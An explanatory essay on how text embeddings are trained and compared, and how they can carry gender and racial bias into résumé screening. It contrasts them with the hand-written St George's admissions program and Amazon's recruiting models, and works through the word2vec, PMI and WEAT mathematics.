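# Embeddings and other learned representations: whether their effects can be predicted and read, and who answers for discrimination nobody foresaw

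## What is an embedding, and how is it made?

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a trained model produces to represent something, such as a word, a document, an image or a person. Training arranges the numbers so that things people would consider similar get lists that are close together. Site search, product recommendations and chatbots that look up answers in a company's files commonly use embeddings. Embeddings are one kind of learned representation, the numbers any trained model uses to represent its input, which are set by training rather than written by a programmer.

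Suppose an employer advertises for an accountant and 500 people apply. The employer's software sends the text of the advertisement to an embedding model and gets back a vector, an ordered list of perhaps 1,536 numbers. It does the same for each résumé. Then it scores each résumé by how closely its vector's direction matches that of the advertisement's vector, and passes the top 50 to a recruiter. The software eliminates the other 450 applicants, although no one wrote a rule for eliminating them.

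Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated résumé screening with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. Employers generally screen candidates after gathering them and before interviewing anyone. It is hard to establish how many employers use embeddings for this, because most commercial screening tools are proprietary and closed to external review.

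Employers in the United States may not base hiring decisions on protected characteristics, which Wilson and Caliskan list as race, colour, religion, sex (including pregnancy, sexual orientation and gender identity), national origin, age from 40 upwards, disability and genetic information. Résumés rarely state these characteristics, but a first name often suggests sex and race, and a graduation year roughly indicates age. Information that stands in for a protected characteristic is called a proxy. An embedding model processes all the text it receives, including proxies, and any part of that text can change the vector.

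Can the makers of an embedding model predict how it will rank people, or work this out by inspecting its numbers? If they can't, who is accountable when the ranking puts a protected group at a disadvantage? Audits that change only the names on otherwise identical résumés suggest that this is a practical concern.

### From two vectors to one score

OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, includes a sample of a model's output, with numbers that round to −0.0069, −0.0053, −0.00005 and −0.0240. The full vector has 1,536 numbers for OpenAI's smaller current model and 3,072 for the larger one, whether the input was a sentence or a ten-page policy. None of the numbers has a label. Digital Matters' *What Are Embeddings?* (2026), a guide for web teams, likens each number to a position on a hidden scale that the model learned in training. That is a fair first picture if the reader doesn't expect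 the scales to have names. A network can store more features than it has coordinates by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition, so a single coordinate may not mean anything by itself.

What carries the information is how vectors lie relative to one another, and the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}}$$

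The numerator multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the advertisement is (3, 4) and two applicants are A = (4, 3) and B = (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. For A the numerator is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For B it is 3×5 + 4×0 = 15, so the cosine is 15/25 = 0.60, and A ranks above B. An applicant at (6, 8) would score 1, because that vector points in the same direction as the advertisement's, even though it is twice as long. OpenAI scales all its vectors to length 1 beforehand, so the denominator is 1 and the cosine equals the numerator. Ranking by ordinary straight-line distance then gives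 the same order.

Digital Matters cautions that a similarity score of 0.8 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores from the same model. The differences between scores can also be small. In Wilson and Caliskan's simulation, résumés from the same occupation as the job description scored higher than résumés from other occupations, which is evidence that the method picks up something relevant, but the average gap was 0.0437. A shift of a few hundredths, which would pass for noise in many settings, is about as large as the average difference between an accountant's résumé and a non-accountant's for an accounting job.

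In the full procedure, which engineers call retrieval, the software embeds each document once and stores the vectors, often in a database built for the purpose. When a query arrives, the software embeds it with the same model, computes the similarities and returns the most similar documents. Many models are also designed for queries that begin with a short instruction describing the task. Wilson and Caliskan treated the job description as the query and wrote ten versions of the instruction, because changing its wording also changes the query's vector.

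### Learning from neighbouring words

Embeddings became popular with a 2013 paper by Tomas Mikolov, Kai Chen, Greg Corrado and Jeffrey Dean, whose method later got the name word2vec. It came in two designs, and the better known is skip-gram. The program gives every word in the vocabulary a vector of random numbers and then goes through a very large body of text one word at a time. At each word it tries to predict the words nearby. Take the phrase "the accountant audited the books". With "audited" in the centre, the correct neighbours include "accountant" and "books". The probability that the model gives to a neighbour $o$ of a centre word $c$ is

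$$P(o\mid c)=\frac{\exp(u_o\cdot v_c)}{\sum_{w}\exp(u_w\cdot v_c)}$$

where $v$ is a word's vector when it stands in the centre, $u$ is a second vector for the same word when it appears as a neighbour, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program then nudges the numbers in whatever direction would have made the true neighbours more probable, and moves on. (Summing over the whole vocabulary is slow, so later versions compare the true neighbour with a handful of random words instead.)

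After a program has been trained on enough text to guess neighbouring words, "accountant" and "bookkeeper" have similar vectors because they occur among similar words, although nobody labelled either as an occupation. The training also produces a direction corresponding to gender. Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". Pairs such as a country and its capital also lined up along consistent directions.

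Word2vec has one vector per word, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a river bank or a savings bank. Current models process a whole passage at once and return a vector for the passage, so the surrounding words can help distinguish the two meanings.

### Pulling matches together and pushing the rest apart

Makers of current text-embedding models usually start from a language model that has already learned to predict text, and train it further on pairs: a question and a passage that answers it, say, or two sentences with the same meaning. The objective is a contrastive loss, a number that is low when the members of a pair are more similar to each other than to anything else in view. The team behind *Mecellem Models* (2026), a project on Turkish legal text, tried the standard form, known as InfoNCE, on 920,106 examples translated from a web-search dataset. For a single query the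 loss is

$$\ell=-\ln\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+e^{s_1/\tau}+\dots+e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

Here $s_+$ is the query's similarity to the document that matches it, and $s_1$ to $s_k$ are its similarities to the other candidate documents. Each similarity is typically a cosine. Training minimizes the average of this loss over many queries. The designer picks the temperature $\tau$, a small number; the smaller it is, the more the loss depends on the other candidates most similar to the query.

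Suppose a query has similarity 0.8 with its match, 0.6 with a near miss and 0.1 with an unrelated passage, and that $\tau$ is 0.1. The three exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 3. The match accounts for 88% of the total, so the loss is −ln 0.88, or 0.13. Training then adjusts each of the model's weights (the numbers that turn an input into a vector) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the match rises to 0.85 and the near miss falls to 0.5, the match accounts for 97% of the total and the loss drops to 0.03.

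The unrelated passage contributed almost nothing in that example, which is why designers look for near misses, called hard negatives. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes a set of models for finding document pages, used another embedding model to search the collection for the pages most similar to each query. It discarded any page whose similarity to the query was at least 95% of the true match's, because that page might be a correct answer that nobody had marked.

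Language models can supply the matching pairs too. According to *HiNS* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding models learned partly from pairs written by language models, and the developers then merged several models into one. So other models may have written or selected the examples that determine which texts a current embedding model treats as alike. When there are tens of millions of pairs, probably no one has looked at more than a small fraction of them, and the pairs may have nothing to do with jobs.

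### What the designer chooses

People choose the starting model and its size, the length of the vector, the data, the objective and the training settings. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) describes a family of models with 0.8 to 9 billion weights and a training set of 51 million pairs from 122 datasets. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes three stages: broad contrastive training, then a retrieval stage with hard negatives, then a mixture of tasks that includes classification and clustering. It also gives the size of the initial adjustment step (0.00003) and the number of passes over the data. Part of that data is secret because contracts forbid its disclosure.

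Training sets every weight, and the weights determine every coordinate of the vector for a given input. In word2vec the vectors are themselves weights, so one could in principle print them all as a dictionary. A current model has no such dictionary because it computes a new vector for each new text. Its designer chooses the number of coordinates, such as 1,536, but not which features of the text affect each one.

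Some embeddings can be shortened after they are made. Some developers train the model so that the first 64 or 256 coordinates work as a shorter embedding, a technique called Matryoshka, after the nested dolls. OpenAI reports that embeddings from its larger model, cut from 3,072 numbers to 256, still outperform the 1,536-number embeddings of an older OpenAI model on a standard benchmark.

### One model, many users

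Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, and it can take little computing time. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning three existing biomedical language models on 72,034 triplets, each made of a text, a match and a hard negative. The program processed 128 examples at a time and, for each text, treated the other 127 as further negatives. Fine-tuning took 5.8 hours on 64 processor cores for one model and 14.8 hours for the slowest.

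Because fine-tuning takes much less computation than training from scratch, developers build embedding models from existing models. The three that Wilson and Caliskan tested all derive from Mistral-7B, a general language model. Two groups fine-tuned it separately to make E5-mistral and GritLM, and a third then fine-tuned E5-mistral to make SFR-Embedding-Mistral. Jina AI made *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) from two Alibaba models, starting with a small Qwen3 language model and training it to imitate the outputs of a larger Qwen3 embedding model. Any associations the base model learned are present when this further training starts, and later developers may or may not alter them.

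Most firms at the end of such a chain do not train a model. Some download the weights and run the model themselves, while others send text to a provider and pay by the amount of text. OpenAI says its smaller model can embed roughly 62,500 pages per dollar, so embedding a thousand two-page résumés would cost about three cents.

Only partial counts exist of which embedding models firms use in late 2026. OpenRouter's *Text Embedding Models* ranks models by how much text they processed in one week through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers. In late November the top three were Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding 8B, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's bge-m3. The rest of the top ten came from Alibaba, OpenAI, Perplexity, Google and Voyage AI. The ranking excludes use by customers who deal with a provider directly.

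However, in a snapshot of 9 July 2026, Friedman (2026), in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found that the most downloaded model of any kind on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, was a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255.4 million downloads. One automated system can download the same file thousands of times, so the figure is a better indication of how widely developers build the model into software than of how many people rely on it.

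Companies keep releasing new models. Cohere released Embed 5 on 30 September 2026, and on 6 October Dua and Schechter Vera (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, introduced a lightweight open model from Google that handles more than text. But vectors from different models are generally not comparable, so a firm that switches has to embed its whole collection again. Makers evidently regard this as an obstacle. In *Embed 5*, Cohere advertises that the model's two versions share one space, so customers can search an existing index with either. Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, describes how Nvidia added document images to its model but left the text vectors unchanged so that customers would not have to embed their text again. The work of switching probably helps explain why older models remain in heavy use.

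Users can find out more about some models than others. Xie notes that among leading models that handle both text and images, Google, Amazon and ByteDance offer access only through their own services, while Alibaba, Tencent and Nvidia release the weights. Neither group publishes its full data, recipes and code for the later stages of training. OpenEmbed's are published, though it is built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. Nvidia's licence permits commercial use, and the company provides instructions for adapting its model to a particular field. An employer could therefore lawfully fine-tune the model on past hiring records without knowing all the data and methods used to train it.

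OpenAI tells customers that they own the vectors it returns and are responsible for ensuring that the text they send violates no applicable law. That clause concerns the input, so it does little to settle who is responsible when résumés that were lawful to send are ranked in a discriminatory order.

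## What does explicit code show a reader that an embedding does not?

Explicit code lets a reader look up the rules a program applies. In the 1980s, a program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London gave worse scores to women and to applicants with non-European names. A person had written its instructions and weights, so anyone with access to the program could read the penalties. This gave investigators firm evidence, but several people at the school had known about the rules for years and had kept using them. In the 2010s, by contrast, Amazon built recruiting models that learned in training to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", a penalty nobody had chosen.

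### St George's Hospital Medical School

Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, began writing the program in the 1970s. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, assessors were then rejecting about three-quarters of roughly 2,500 applicants a year on the written application alone. Those who got an interview had about a 70% chance of an offer, so this first screening decided most cases. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped a program would be more consistent than a group of assessors.

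By 1982 the program did all the initial selection at St George's (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988, *A blot on the profession*, *British Medical Journal*). The application form did not mention race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth. The program then calculated a score that determined who got an interview. According to IEEE Spectrum, the penalty was 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 points for being a woman. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

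Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered the penalties by chance. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (Collier, 2020), he recalls passing an office in November 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Evans said only the first version would get an interview. High scores evidently counted against applicants, whereas IEEE Spectrum describes points taken off. The sizes agree, though, since 15 and 3 add up to the 18-point difference Collier saw.

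Collier changed two entries and compared the outputs, without reading any of the program. Anyone could do the same with an embedding. Other people could have read the rules but left them in place. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When Evans raised concerns in 1984, a manager told him to keep the matter confidential. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review in which staff noticed that name and place of birth affected the score. Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. When Collier confronted him in 1986, Franglen replied that it used to be worse.

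Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. According to IEEE Spectrum, discrimination was common in British universities at the time, but St George's was unusual because it had written its discrimination into a program, where the commission could find concrete proof. A minister told Parliament that the commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, 1988). The commission decided not to issue a formal notice. St George's changed its procedures and offered places to three people it had turned down.

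Lowry and Macpherson report that Franglen analysed how staff chose candidates and then modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. In *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem*, a blog post recalling a conversation with the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, Buckley (2016) says that the program adjusted its own weights to fit earlier years' admissions and also marked down applicants from working-class postcodes. The other accounts describe a person making the adjustments and do not mention postcodes, so the evidence for automatic training is weak.

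Either way, the weights reproduced past human decisions, as a trained model's weights often do. Checking the program against the panel could not have exposed the bias, because the panel's decisions were the standard. A reader could see what each penalty was for because the program used named entries, such as sex and surname.

### Amazon's recruiting models

Dastin (2018) based the Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* on interviews with five unnamed people familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, to rate applicants from one to five stars. Each model recognized about 50,000 terms that had appeared on past candidates' résumés. The models were trained on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

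By 2015 the company had realized that the ratings for software developers and other technical staff were not gender-neutral. The models penalized the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and gave lower ratings to graduates of two all-women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés. The engineers edited the models to be neutral towards the terms they had found. Dastin's sources said the models might still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way.

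Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Bias was one reason, and another was that the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Dastin does not report how the engineers noticed the penalties, or whether the models used embeddings at all. If each term had its own weight, an engineer could have sorted the terms by weight and looked at the lowest. The later edits suggest that the team could at least single out individual terms. Amazon's models were probably easier to read than an embedding, because the terms kept their names even though training set the weights. But 500 models with 50,000 terms each make 25 million combinations of model and term, so a reader has to know what to look for. "Women's" is an obvious candidate,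 but a reader would have to count which applicants use "executed" to see a problem with it.

### Printing an embedding in full

Software can print everything that goes into an embedding's similarity score. A printout might show that coordinate 412 added 0.003 to an applicant's score. That figure would be exact but wouldn't explain the score, because coordinate 412 has no name.

Rotating all the vectors by the same angle changes what each coordinate holds but leaves every score the same. In the earlier example, the advertisement (3, 4) and applicant A (4, 3) had a cosine of 0.96, and each coordinate contributed a product of 12, or half of the score. A rotation can turn the advertisement into (5, 0) and the applicant into (4.8, −1.4). The cosine is still 0.96, but the products are now 24 and 0, so the first coordinate accounts for the whole score. The ranking of applicants does not change either.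 There is therefore no fixed answer to which coordinate was responsible for a rejection. At St George's, a reader could tell whether a non-European name was responsible, because the penalty for it was a separate item.

Printing the model's weights doesn't help either. All three models that Wilson and Caliskan tested are based on Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. At 500 to a page, they would fill 14 million pages.

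Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret, the people looking at it may lack the technical skill to understand it, or the mathematics of a model with very many variables may not correspond to any human-scale reasoning. St George's had the first two. Evans's manager wanted the matter kept confidential, and the Dean told Collier that he would not understand the program. Outsiders with access and some skill could get past both obstacles. Only some makers of embeddings release their weights, and most employers would need an expert to read the code. But even an expert with the complete weights still faces the third problem, the mismatch between the model's mathematics and human reasoning.

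Building on Burrell's list, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that secrecy and the need for expertise are old problems, and that machine learning stands out because its models can be inscrutable, non-intuitive or both. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot understand them by inspection. Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person can work out mentally what the model would do with a given input.

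Selbst and Barocas name four properties that affect how hard this is:

- In a linear model, a given change in an input always changes the output by the same amount.
- In a monotonic one, increasing an input always moves the output in the same direction.
- In a continuous one, a small change in an input doesn't cause a sudden jump.
- A model's dimensionality is the number of variables it considers, and people struggle to picture more than three at once.

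A simple table of points is easy to work through because a 15-point penalty lowers the score by 15 points whatever the applicant's grades. Only the last step of an embedding system works this way. For a fixed advertisement and vectors of length 1, the score is a linear function of the résumé's vector. The step from text to vector is not linear, and the same word can raise one résumé's score and lower another's, depending on the words around it.

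In 2018 Selbst and Barocas were less worried about models whose features have no ready meaning because, they reasoned, models for decisions like credit mostly used features that experts had defined, such as length of employment. That reasoning doesn't apply to an employer who ranks résumés by their embeddings.

With a non-intuitive model, people can state the relationship it relies on but cannot find a sensible reason for it. Amazon's preference for the word "executed" is close to an example, at least until someone compares men's and women's résumés. With an embedding, a reader can seldom ask whether the rule makes sense, because nobody has been able to state it. Even a clear statement of the rule might not settle whether it is justified, so Selbst and Barocas also want developers to document how they built the model and which alternatives they rejected.

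In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) separates three things a person might know about a system. Functional transparency is knowing what algorithm it follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and the data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. Collier, for instance, learned something about two runs of the St George's program without seeing its code.

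An employer that runs a downloaded embedding model could record the résumé, every intermediate number, the final vector and the score, and could read the code that multiplies the weights. Creel points out that a person can trace every unit of a smaller neural network and still not know why it classified an image correctly, or how much each unit contributed. Creel also distinguishes the algorithm that does the learning from the one it produces. Developers of an embedding know the learning algorithm precisely, because they chose it, but they cannot state the learned procedure that places one accountant's résumé nearer to the advertisement than another's.

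### Hand-written programs can be unpredictable too

The contrast between code and embeddings looks weaker when the code is large. Creel discusses climate models, which scientists assemble from separate models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Programmers make the parts work together by adding kludges, local fixes with no basis in theory. With enough kludges, nobody may be able to say what algorithm the whole model follows, even though people wrote every line.

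People can also miss plain mistakes when they read code. Creel cites scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, who ran the same model in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. Like Collier, they compared the outputs, and they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about even though the code was available.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, also sets a mathematical limit. No general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text.

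For example, suppose a checking program could determine whether any given scoring program ever scores a woman below an otherwise identical man. Take any other program, P, and write a scoring program that first runs P to the end and then scores applicants, deducting 3 points from women. This scoring program discriminates if P finishes, and scores no one if P runs forever. If the checking program examined it, its answer would also tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checking program cannot exist.

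Rice's theorem has limited bearing on hiring software. It rules out any single method of analysis that works for all programs, but people can still analyse a particular program, and a short table of points is easy to analyse. The theorem also doesn't explain why embeddings are hard to read, or give any reason to think that code in general is predictable and embeddings are not. A typical embedding model accepts texts up to some maximum length and stops after a limited number of calculations, so in principle someone could try every possible text. In practice there are far too many, since Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, which allows more than 10^2,252 different texts of 500 pieces. An embedding is hard to check because of its size and because its parts have no labels.

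### What a readable rule leaves out

A person can understand a rule completely and still not know whom it affects. Suppose a program deducts 10 points from applicants who live in a certain postcode district, and that 800 white and 200 Black people apply. If 10% of each group lives in the district, the rule penalizes 80 white and 20 Black applicants, so both groups lose points at the same rate. If 5% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black applicants live there, it penalizes 40 and 120, and a Black applicant is twelve times as likely to lose points. The code is the same in both cases, so a reader needs data about the applicants to tell them apart.

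Creel makes a similar point about risk scores in criminal justice, which often count a person's previous arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the score carries that bias into bail and sentencing decisions. To find the bias, an investigator has to know how the police came to make the arrests in the data, because the algorithm and the code do not show it.

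At St George's the available figures were misleading. Lowry and Macpherson note that 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so the school with the written penalty looked more open. The comparison meant little without the number of applicants with non-European names at each school. The application form did not record race, and the commission recommended adding the question. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minority applicants should require them to identify themselves. An employer that ranks résumés by embedding also needs to know applicants' race to interpret its figures, so explicit code has no advantage here.

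### Differences of degree and a difference of kind

Predictability is a matter of degree. A table of points is easy to predict, a climate model is hard, and an embedding model with billions of weights is generally harder still. How the weights were set does not cleanly distinguish explicit code from embeddings either, because Franglen adjusted the weights in his code until its results matched past decisions.

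Explicit code differs in kind from an embedding because a programmer gives its parts their meaning. A programmer who writes a penalty for women has to refer to women somehow, and another person can find that reference, though in a large program the search may take months and a badly chosen label may mislead. Training attaches no meaning to the coordinates of an embedding. Researchers can try to supply descriptions afterwards, for example with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a small number of active features, but they then have to test whether each description is right.

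If a program's table of points has no entry for sex, a reader can be sure that the program does not use sex directly, although another entry may be a proxy for it. A reader cannot be sure of even that much from an embedding's weights. The effect of a correction is also harder to predict with an embedding. Deleting a 15-point penalty from the table changes the score of everyone it applied to by exactly 15 points, but an embedding has no single number to delete.

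The Commission for Racial Equality held that all staff who take part in selection are responsible for finding out what a selection program contains. At St George's, they could have asked for the list of entries and weights. An employer that uses an embedding can obtain every number and still not know whether the system penalizes women, so it has to test for this. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, argues that inscrutability does not excuse the people who build or use such a system. But inscrutability does change what an investigator can prove. At St George's, the commission could point to a written penalty that staff had known about and kept. With an embedding, an investigator can show that the scores are unequal but cannot use the weights as evidence that anyone knew about the inequality.

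## How do associations that nobody specified get into an embedding?

Skip-gram gives similar vectors to words that occur near similar words, so an occupation that writers mostly mention near "he" ends up close to male words. A small table of word counts can show how this happens.

### Counting neighbours

Suppose a program goes through some text and records one million pairs of neighbouring words. "Engineer", "librarian", "brother" and "sister" each occur in 1,000 pairs, and "he", "she" and "office" are each the neighbour in 10,000. If words fell in random order, each combination would turn up about 1,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 times. These are the (invented) actual counts:

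| Word | Near "he" | Near "she" | Near "office" |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| librarian | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| brother | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| sister | 10 | 40 | 10 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares each count with the count expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

Here #(w,c) is the number of times word $w$ occurs with neighbour $c$, #(w) and #(c) are their separate totals, and |D| is the number of pairs. With logarithms to base 2, a count of 40 gives a PMI of 2 and a count of 10 gives 0. The row for "engineer" becomes the vector (2, 0, 2), "brother" becomes (2, 0, 0) and "sister" (0, 2, 0). The cosine similarity of "engineer" is then 0.71 with "brother" and 0 with "sister". "Engineer" and "brother" can be similar without ever occurring together, because their similarity comes only from their shared neighbour "he". If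 writers had used "he" and "she" 20 times each near "engineer", its cosine similarity with each word would be 0.41.

Skip-gram does not build such a table, but in 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that the best solution to its training objective contains almost the same numbers. They analysed the version that compares each real neighbour with $k$ random words. For one pair of words, with $x$ as the dot product of their two vectors, training tries to maximize

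$$\#(w,c)\,\ln\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\ln\sigma(-x),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The first term rewards a high $x$ every time the pair really occurs, and the second rewards a low $x$ every time the pair comes up at random. They balance when $e^x$ equals the number of real occurrences divided by the number of random ones, so $x=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\ln k$, with PMI now in natural logarithms.

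In the example, with $k$ = 5, "engineer" is paired with "he" 40 times in the text and about 50 times at random, so the best $x$ is ln(40/50), or −0.22. For "she" it is ln(10/50), or −1.61. The gap of 1.39 is ln 4, because writers used "he" with "engineer" four times as often as "she".

The proof assumes that the vectors have enough coordinates for every dot product to take its best value independently. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that this requires at least as many coordinates as there are words, though later work relaxed the condition. Real embeddings have far fewer coordinates than words. When Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and $k$ = 5, the result was 36% away from the objective's best possible value with 500 coordinates, and 7% away with 1,000. Training gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs than to errors on rare ones, so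 the vectors of uncommon words, including uncommon names, probably reflect the counts least accurately.

There is no comparably simple formula for current models, but the language models they start from could also have learned who is usually mentioned with what.

### A direction for gender

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found gender bias in a word2vec embedding made from Google News articles, even though professional journalists wrote many of the articles. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a direction, then used dot products to measure how far along it other words lay. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian, with bookkeeper eighth. Those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher.

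Ten crowd workers in the United States rated each occupation as stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions in the embedding. Those positions had a correlation of 0.81 with the occupations' positions in GloVe, an embedding that other researchers had made from web pages by a different method, so neither the news articles nor word2vec can be the whole explanation.

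A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender in an embedding, because a word like "man" can also mean humanity or be an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, such as "daughter" and "son", and computed the difference between the two words' vectors in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, but one direction accounted for most of their variation, and it became known as the gender direction. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute value of the cosine with this direction was 0.08.

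They also used a program to generate 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y". At least half of the crowd workers judged 72 of the analogies appropriate (such as queen and king) and 29 stereotyped (such as nurse and surgeon).

These results depend on all the words that occur around a word, not only on how often two particular words occur together. The vector for "nurse" is closer to "female", even though "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse". Writers tend to leave out what they expect readers to assume, so a simple count of those phrases would make nursing look like a male occupation.

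Gender can also affect the similarity of two words when neither refers to it. "Receptionist" and "bookkeeper" are both closer to "softball" than to "football". By Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure, gender accounts for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", and 20% of that between "bookkeeper" and "softball". A hobby on a résumé could therefore shift an applicant's score for an office job. Bolukbasi and colleagues then removed the gender direction, but later researchers disputed the results.

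### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure associations that people may not admit to. It times people as they sort words by pressing keys, and most are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted the test to embeddings by replacing speed with cosine similarity. (Caliskan-Islam is the Caliskan of the résumé-screening study.) The journal *Science* published the work in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

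The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. A single word's association is its average cosine with $A$ minus its average cosine with $B$:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the gap between the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of the association across all the target words:

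$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

The maximum is 2. To get a p-value, the researcher splits the target words into two equal-sized sets in every possible way and counts how often the gap is larger than the observed one.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the test on a GloVe embedding of 840 billion words of web text, with word lists from the psychological studies:

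| Association tested | Embedding | People |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Male names with career words, female names with family words | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 1.06 | 0.82 |
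| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.24 | 1.47 |

The associations in the two columns have the same direction, but their sizes are not comparable, because the variation is between words in one column and between people in the other.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also tested names from a field experiment that sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés. In that experiment, applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than applicants with African American names and the same résumé. In the embedding, the European American names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the word list. Treating closeness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an interview is a large assumption. The researchers also dropped some names that were too rare in the text.

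They also found that, across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in the job, according to US labour statistics for 2015. The embedding had picked up this fact about the labour market in the same way as it had picked up the association between insects and unpleasantness. The word "bias" can therefore cover accurate statistics as well as prejudices, and nothing in the vectors separates the two. An accurate statistic about an occupation can still do harm when software uses it to rank an individual applicant.

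### What the tests can and cannot establish

An effect size near 2 can come from strong or weak associations. In the invented table, "engineer" has an association of 0.71 with "brother" over "sister", and "librarian" has −0.71. With only those two targets, $d$ is exactly 2. If the associations were 0.01 and −0.01, $d$ would still be 2, because the formula divides by the spread. The test therefore shows how cleanly two sets of words separate, not how far apart they are. An employer interested in rankings would need to know the distance too.

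The thesis *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with the test for another reason, citing a 2019 proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues that it systematically overestimates bias. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test mixes associations people openly express with those they are unaware of, and so measures neither properly. This matters more to psychologists than to an employer, since either kind of association can affect a score.

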